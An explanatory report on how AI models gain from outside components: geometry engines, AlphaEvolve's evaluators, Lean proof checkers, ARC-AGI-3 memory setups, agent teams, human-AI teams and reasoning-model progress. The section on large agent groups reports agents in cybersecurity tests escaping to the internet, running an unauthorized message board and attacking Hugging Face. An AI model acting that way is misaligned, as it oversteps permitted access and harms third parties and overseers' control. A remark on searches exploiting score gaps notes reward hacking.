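Suppose that triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and AlphaGeometry has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first derives every fact it can. If the goal is not among them, the language model adds a point to the diagram, here the midpoint D of BC. The engine can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the model keeps adding points for up to 16 rounds.

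The engine has no rule for choosing among the infinitely many such points. A language model can guess a promising one but makes mistakes in long deductions. Trinh and colleagues tested both on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high school students.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
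| Engine with GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with AlphaGeometry's own language model | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's own model has no separate score. In the loop it only suggests points, so it would prove nothing by itself. If its score is taken as zero, the additive interaction is 11 problems, and the multiplicative interaction is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

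Extra computing time does not explain the gain. The engine alone stops when it can deduce no new facts, usually within minutes, so a faster computer would not help it solve more problems. The version with hand-written rules was given as much computation as AlphaGeometry, 250 processors for an hour and a half, and solved seven fewer problems than AlphaGeometry did.

GPT-4 was far larger than AlphaGeometry's language model, which had only 151 million parameters, yet it helped the engine solve only one more problem than it solved alone. The smaller model helped more because it was trained on the engine's proofs. The researchers ran the engine on nearly a billion random diagrams and traced each derived fact back to the points its proof required. Any point that the proof used but the theorem did not mention became an example of a useful addition. The researchers trained the model on 100 million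 of these proofs, then again on the 9 million that contained added points. When they skipped the first stage, which consisted mostly of pure deductions, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25. The model only suggests points and leaves the deductions to the engine, so training on deductions apparently helps it suggest points the engine can use.

The results also contain a small factorial test. The engine's older part applies geometric rules, and its new part does algebra with angles, ratios and lengths. The older part alone solved 7 of the 30 problems. Hand-written rules for adding points raised that to 9, algebra instead raised it to 14, and both together raised it to 18. Adding the gains predicts 16, while multiplying the proportional gains predicts 18, so the two additions showed no interaction on a multiplicative scale. With only 30 problems, though, a difference of one or two could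 be due to chance.

On a broader set of 231 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the version with hand-written rules solved 92.2%. A model that chooses points well matters most on hard problems, because the engine and a few simple rules can solve most easier ones.

### A language model and a program that keeps score

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced at Google DeepMind, works on any problem for which a computer can score the answers. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns its score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

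1. It picks a program from a database, along with other good programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. Promising programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator deciding which survive. One problem was to arrange as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. On more than 50 open mathematical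 problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

Novikov and colleagues removed five parts one at a time. They tested each removal on matrix multiplication, and also tested the first two on the sphere problem.

| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time |
| Context | Left information about the problem out of the prompt |
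| Self-written instructions | Stopped the model from improving its own prompts |
| Changes to the whole file | Let the model change only one function |
| Larger model | Used only a small language model |

Each removal made the results clearly worse with the same amount of compute, averaged over three runs. But the experiment never removed two of these parts at once, so it cannot show how they interact. A comparison with FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, hints at one interaction. FunSearch needed millions of attempts and did no better with larger language models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and improves with better models. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell which change made the larger models useful.

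All of the versions also kept the evaluator, so even without evolution, AlphaEvolve could generate many programs and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) later found that simple methods, the simplest of which asks the model to solve the problem from scratch many times, reached similar mathematical bounds to complex ones when they searched the same kinds of program. It also found that the choice of what to search mattered far more than the method.

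*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), however, found those simple methods worse than AlphaEvolve and an open-source relative, ShinkaEvolve, in all three areas it tested, though it offers another simple method that competes with them. The two papers agree that a good result doesn't require an elaborate evolutionary procedure. Both keep the evaluator, so it is probably the outside component that matters most.

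People also contribute to the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A program that searches for a high score will exploit any gap between the score and what the user wants, so a better search can produce worse answers if the evaluator is poor.

### Olympiad mathematics with and without a prover

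Computers can also check every step of a mathematical proof if it is written in a language such as Lean, introduced in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as addressing a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result.

For the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof, a program that had learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking each attempt. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem because Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, lacked some of the necessary concepts. The two programs solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

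At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems, including one in geometry, and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a formal prover, within the contestants' time limit. Harmonic's program Aristotle also solved five problems, using the formal prover Lean, so at that level a prover no longer led to a higher score. Using Lean still made grading easier, because human experts had to read the proofs written in ordinary language.

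In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% at that year's olympiad, according to the news agency AFP. A system could get that score with or without a prover, so the 2025 results are better evidence that language models can do without one. The best AI score rose by seven points a year, from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, but the scores come from different systems and 42 is the maximum, so they are weak evidence about acceleration.

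### Finding a proof and certifying one

A proof checker can certify a finished proof, or help a model find one by pointing out errors while the model is still working. It can help more with finding long proofs than short ones. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time. It will get a 100-step proof right in about nine attempts out of ten, but a 10,000-step proof in only about one attempt in 22,000. If the checker reports each wrong step as soon as it appears, and the model can retry that step, the model needs only about ten extra steps to complete the long proof.

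Some recent results used a proof checker mainly to certify arguments that had already been found. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments at a total cost of roughly $2,000. People then worked with the model to write them up as papers, and the model translated each argument into Lean only after that.

Certification matters because experts can misjudge a plausible proof. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. The company thought at least five were very likely correct. It had also believed its solution to the second problem, until mathematicians outside the company found that it was wrong.

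The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which covered 372 mathematical problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of errors. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it got publishable results on about 9% of them. OpenAI used a single prompt for most problems, and the computation per result was equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

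About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, have checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. People have to check the other 400 or so, and OpenAI warned that results without such code may contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The model could therefore produce mathematics faster than people could confirm it. When that happens, checking becomes the bottleneck, and a proof checker removes much of it even if it contributed nothing to the ideas.

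The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, illustrates both uses of a checker. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

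A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers put the vetted statement in its own file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

The proof started from a combination of two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean did not supply the main ideas, but Claude must have used it while writing the proof, because even an author who made only one error per ten million lines would have less than a one-in-five chance of writing 17 million lines without an error.

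That need may have come partly from the proof's form. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared on November 25. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks of both versions. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers with help from three AI models. After two days the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The formal proof was complete before mathematicians understood it, so their confidence in it came from the checkers. Claude and Alpöge could have had the same ideas without Lean, but nobody else could have confirmed within a day that they were right.

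### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games. A model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The same model can score very differently depending on the software that connects it to the games.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
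|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adaptation changes what the model retains between actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's version keeps the reasoning and summarizes the record when it gets too long. The company gives no scores for either change alone, so it is unclear from the figures whether the two changes strengthened each other.

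*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports scores that show another interaction, between reasoning effort and setup. Going from low to maximum effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% in the adapted one. Longer reasoning probably made up for some of the lost memory. The additive rule would predict a score above 100% for both changes together, so the ceiling explains at least part of the shortfall. At maximum effort, the adapted run cost about $17,000 and the standard run about $26,000, so the adapted setup's higher score didn't come from using more computation.

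OpenAI argues that the adapted setup matches how its models are trained and how customers use them. On that view, the adaptation adds no outside component, and the standard setup is closer to a test with part of the system removed. ARC Prize answers that a shared, minimal setup lets people compare models from different companies, and that a truly general AI should manage with its own notes. It now publishes both scores. The 100% that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for GPT-6.2 Astra measures the model together with its memory, not the model alone.

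The choice of setup can affect which model scores highest. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% in the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while ARC Prize's list puts it slightly behind, at 97.7%. The second gap is small given that GPT-6 Astra's own adapted scores varied by about three points between effort levels.

### Whether models absorb outside components

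Later models can often do by themselves what earlier ones needed an outside component to do. This can happen when developers use the combined system to produce good answers and then train the next model on them. Novikov and colleagues call this a natural next step for AlphaEvolve. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from its own search in a similar way, although it remained much weaker without that search.

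Olympiad geometry is good evidence of absorption. In 2024 Google DeepMind still needed a special engine for it, but in 2025 its general model wrote a geometry proof in ordinary language. Specialized proving models may also be absorbed. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving that translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved that the translated program works for every possible input. Results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the pattern too. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the standard setup, which has poor memory, than GPT-5.6 Sol did with a setup that has better memory, though they played different sets of games.

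The absorption is incomplete, since the adapted setup still adds 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score. A year after AlphaEvolve's release, Google DeepMind (2026) described continuing uses in science, electricity grids and computing, though the company has reasons to promote its own product. Prompts can also make up for what a model doesn't yet do reliably. When OpenAI published the prompt behind one successful proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" to make the model put in enough effort.

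Whether a model can absorb a component probably depends on what the component supplies. Choosing a useful point in a diagram is a skill, which a model can learn from examples. The running time of a new program is a fact about a particular computer, and even an excellent model can only estimate it until someone runs the program. A proof checker supplies an independent check. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but its check of its own proof is weaker evidence than a separate program's, because whatever led the model to make an error may also keep it from noticing. The AI that de Moura describes replaced a specialized prover, but it still needed Lean to check its proofs.

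Models can also build the components they lack. In a separate test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for the combat rules and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The model was still combined with tools, but no human engineer had to design them.

Absorption makes it risky to assume in a forecast that an emergent gain will last. The geometry engine and its language model together solved 11 more problems than the engine alone. If a later model can solve 28 of the 30 problems by itself, the engine can add at most two. A forecaster who adds the full gain from the engine to the improvement in the model would count much of the same progress twice.

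## Teams of AI agents and teams of people with AI

Developers can also connect a model to other models, or to people. Genewein and colleagues describe large groups of AI agents (models that act repeatedly and react to the results) as one of four routes to superintelligence. Human-level agents might form fully automated corporations, divide up the work and have abilities "far superior to the mere sum of their parts". This is the most ambitious version of the interaction claim, and they acknowledge that researchers understand emergence in such groups poorly. They attribute the collective intelligence of human organizations mainly to parallel work and to diversity through specialization. Today's AI groups often gain from parallel work alone, because the "specialists" are usually one general model with different instructions. It is an open question whether near-copies of one model can produce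 the synergies of a diverse group.

### When a vote beats the voters

In the simplest kind of team, several agents answer the same question separately and then vote. Suppose three agents each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always get the same questions wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the team uses three times as much computation as one agent.

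Copies of one model have the same training, so their errors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the agents all give the same answer to half of the questions and answer the other half independently, still with 70% accuracy. Three agents then reach 74% and eleven reach 81%, but accuracy cannot exceed 85% however many agents vote, because extra votes change nothing on the first half. Voting also makes a weak team less accurate. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

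A vote also discards some correct answers. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, at least one of them is right 97.3% of the time, so a team that can reliably recognize correct answers, for example with a proof checker, could do far better than a majority vote. Voting doesn't require a team, since a developer can ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites research in which this method often beat debate between agents with the same token budget.

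### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most teams had three workers:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or counting votes.
- Centralized: a lead agent hands out tasks, checks the results and combines them.
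- Decentralized: the agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the workers, who can also message one another.

The table shows average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 56% |
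| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% |

The centralized team solved 81% more financial analysis tasks than the single agent. Debating teams did best on office tasks (66%) and web research (35%). Every kind of team did far worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, where the best team solved 35% of tasks. Across all six benchmarks, debating teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for single agents.

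The difference between finance and PlanCraft comes mainly from how well the work divides. To analyze a merger, one agent can read regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can read reports on operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent searched these sources one after another and covered less. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be done separately.

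Kim and colleagues say they gave all systems the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but their other figures suggest that teams used more computation. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 in total. Single agents and centralized teams both solved about 46% of tasks, but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The extra computation makes the teams' losses on PlanCraft more convincing, but it may also explain some of their gain in finance.

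### Checking errors and paying for messages

A lead agent can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. In single-agent runs, 16% to 25% of errors came from losing information established earlier. Teams with a lead agent reduced this share to 8%, while teams of independent agents, which had no lead agent to check their work, stayed at 24%.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These numbers are estimates, based on token records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of the increase in failed tasks. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of 1.3 at most, and could not have risen 17-fold because the single agents already failed at 53% of tasks.

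Checking requires messages, which take up computation. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a centralized team 28 and a hybrid team 44. A total of 4,800 tokens allows nearly 700 per turn over 7 turns but only about 110 over 44, which is too little for much reasoning. Across the architectures, the number of turns rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists further problems, familiar from computer networks, such as conflicting versions of the same work and delays caused by the slowest member.

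The best team size depends on the model and the task. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total tokens per application kept rising with team size.

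### Whether better agents still need a team

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. A better agent leaves fewer errors for other agents to correct, but the team still has to spend effort on coordination. Finance and PlanCraft fit this rule. Terminal-Bench does not fit it well, because single agents solved only 34% of its tasks and the centralized team did worse.

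In a check on 16 pairs of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted for 15 of them whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But each pair was tested on only 20 tasks, so each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and that interaction is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. The single agent's score is still significant by itself, but this shows only that tasks easy for one agent also tend to be easy for a team.

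Three newer models partly support the rule. On web research, GPT-5.2 solved 45% of tasks alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Picking the best of four teams after the fact somewhat overstates these gains.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. If an agent knows C and passes on a summary M, then M can't contain more information about the right answer Y than C does, or I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M) in the notation of information theory. An ideal agent that sees all of C therefore does at least as well as a team that works from summaries of it. Real models can overlook facts in a long or confusing text, so a team that splits up the text may still do better. The argument also doesn't cover agents that gather new information, as the finance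 teams did.

The experiments used questions that require combining several facts, and limited the number of tokens each system could use for thinking. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39%, while debating teams, the best of five team designs, averaged 38%. At every limit except the smallest, the single agent was either best or statistically tied for best. At the smallest limit, 100 tokens, debating teams led by 37% to 29%, but neither system had enough tokens to reason usefully.

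Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team of three: one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations and limited the tokens that each system could write. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent, and without a token limit it at best matched the single agent's score, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

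The result may be due in large part to this team's design. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change a record were carried out exactly as written. In the tied case, switching to a different simulated customer gave the team a 10-point lead. The models were also small, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the experiment is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

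### Groups of thousands

Much larger groups of agents have since solved famous problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which model how fluids flow. The agents proved that a solution can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. They wrote about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

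At the same pace, one agent would need about 100 years to write that much. Parallel work can therefore be decisive even if the agents only divide the search. A single agent might need fewer tokens, since it would not repeat other agents' work, or it might never find the proof. Only a single-agent run with the same budget could show whether the group had an emergent gain. Anthropic's Claude had used far fewer agents in August 2026 for an earlier, partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. It proved that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie where all of them would if the hypothesis were true. The previous proven figure was about 42%. Claude started from more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 agents and wrote about 31 million tokens, roughly 1/4,000 as many as the Navier–Stokes group.

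Agents can also organize themselves without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through another service and turned that service into an unauthorized message board. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had designed this collective behavior, so it was "emergent" in one sense of the word, but it doesn't show that the group was more capable than the same agents working separately.

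### People with AI

Researchers have studied people working with AI for longer than they have studied teams of AI agents. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results below are in Hedges' g, which divides the difference in average performance by the standard deviation so that studies with different scores can be compared.

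| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People performed better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination showed a gain on creation tasks, which involve producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creation tasks and decision tasks, which involve choosing from a fixed set of options, is statistically significant.

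In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on the person knowing when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. If their errors were independent, the person or the AI would be right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on reviews, which is the limit for someone who always picks the better answer. The combination came within five points of that limit on birds, which people could judge well, but fell 19 points short on reviews.

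People can also misjudge how independent an AI's judgment is from their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions and treated them as independent of their own judgment. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. A blurred spot on a scan may mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers.

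### Newer studies of people with AI

Nearly all of these experiments predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate, so it doesn't show that combinations have become worse. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it matches the lesson from the finance teams.

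Conversation may matter too. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two older models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 points and working with Llama by about 16, so both combinations did better than either the people or the model alone. People also improved on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers. A model that fails when asked directly may still explain a useful step to someone who asks about it. The people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI.

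The same method gave a very different result for an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written AI advice but could not reply to it. Their answers improved where the AI was right, but they did worse than people alone on every question it got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible had they always known when to trust the AI.

Practice might help people learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. When participants received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two, perhaps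 because people couldn't learn which explanations to believe. The studies also differed in other ways, so only experiments that vary the feedback directly can show whether it caused the difference.

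## Reasoning models and the faster progress since 2024

Reasoning models combine a pretrained language model, reinforcement learning and extra computation per answer in a single model, whereas teams join models that are already finished. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train the pretrained model further on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The finished model uses more computation per answer because it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies.

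OpenAI released the first widely available reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. It reported that its ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, and that the full version of o1 solved 74%. Several measures of AI progress have risen faster since about that time, so reasoning models are the best candidate for a combination of technologies that sped up the whole field.

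### The same training on different base models

The jump from 12% to 74% doesn't show how much each of the three ingredients contributed. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more informative experiments in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the trained model answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%, so extra computation still helped after training.

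DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, Qwen-32B, which reached 47.0%. The stronger base finished higher, but it may have started higher, so this alone doesn't show an interaction. The smaller model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions written by R1. It could evidently use long reasoning well, but was worse at discovering it by trial and error.

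*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) provides a cleaner test. The researchers gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Because the starting scores were nearly equal, Qwen gained more whether gains are measured as differences, ratios or changes in odds, so the effect of the training depended on the base model.

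The difference came from behaviors that Qwen already showed before the training, such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that fails. After the researchers trained Llama on a few examples of these behaviors, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model sometimes shows by itself.

Reinforcement learning and extra computation partly substitute for each other. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems at least once when given hundreds of attempts. In these experiments, the training mostly meant that models needed fewer attempts to reach solutions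 they could already find. That is still valuable, since a user without an answer key can't pick the right attempt out of hundreds.

For larger models there are only rough comparisons. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defines 130 on the scale and GPT-5 defines 150. Epoch AI's scores include three pairs of models from the same family, one with long reasoning and one without:

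| Family | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

The gains are about equal although the starting points differ by more than seven points, so the stronger models did not benefit more on this scale. But each score has a margin of error of several points, and by mid-2025 developers were also using reinforcement learning on their ordinary models. A newer pair has a much wider gap, with GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant, a version made for quick answers, at 143.6. If the two share a base model, the benefit of reasoning has grown a great deal, but they may differ in other ways.

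### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures of ability to test whether progress had sped up. The first two were the ECI and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

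All four use logarithmic scales, on which any upward bend counts as acceleration. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, and on the other scales each extra point multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem by a constant factor.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where t is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Meaning if it continued |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Constant pace |
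| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | One jump and one change of pace |
| Bent line | At most one bend, at the best-fitting date | One change of pace |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
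| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Ability becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For the time horizon, the exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as Kurzweil predicted for technology in general.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024, measured the curve's prediction errors over the following six months, added the next model to the data, and repeated this until the data ran out. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the period, changed which curve performed best. It ran these tests on four selections of the data, such as only record-setting models or all main releases from three large companies, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

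Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the study establishes that progress sped up but not the shape of the acceleration. Testing on unseen data also doesn't fully remove hindsight, because Epoch AI chose where to split the models after people had noticed the faster progress.

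On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. Epoch AI suggests this as a reason for the steady pace, but WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

### The index through the summer of 2026

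Epoch AI repeated the ECI analysis with data up to September 1, 2026. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, it rose by 14 points a year from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At 6 points a year, the record would not have reached Fable 5's score of 162.5 until about 2029.

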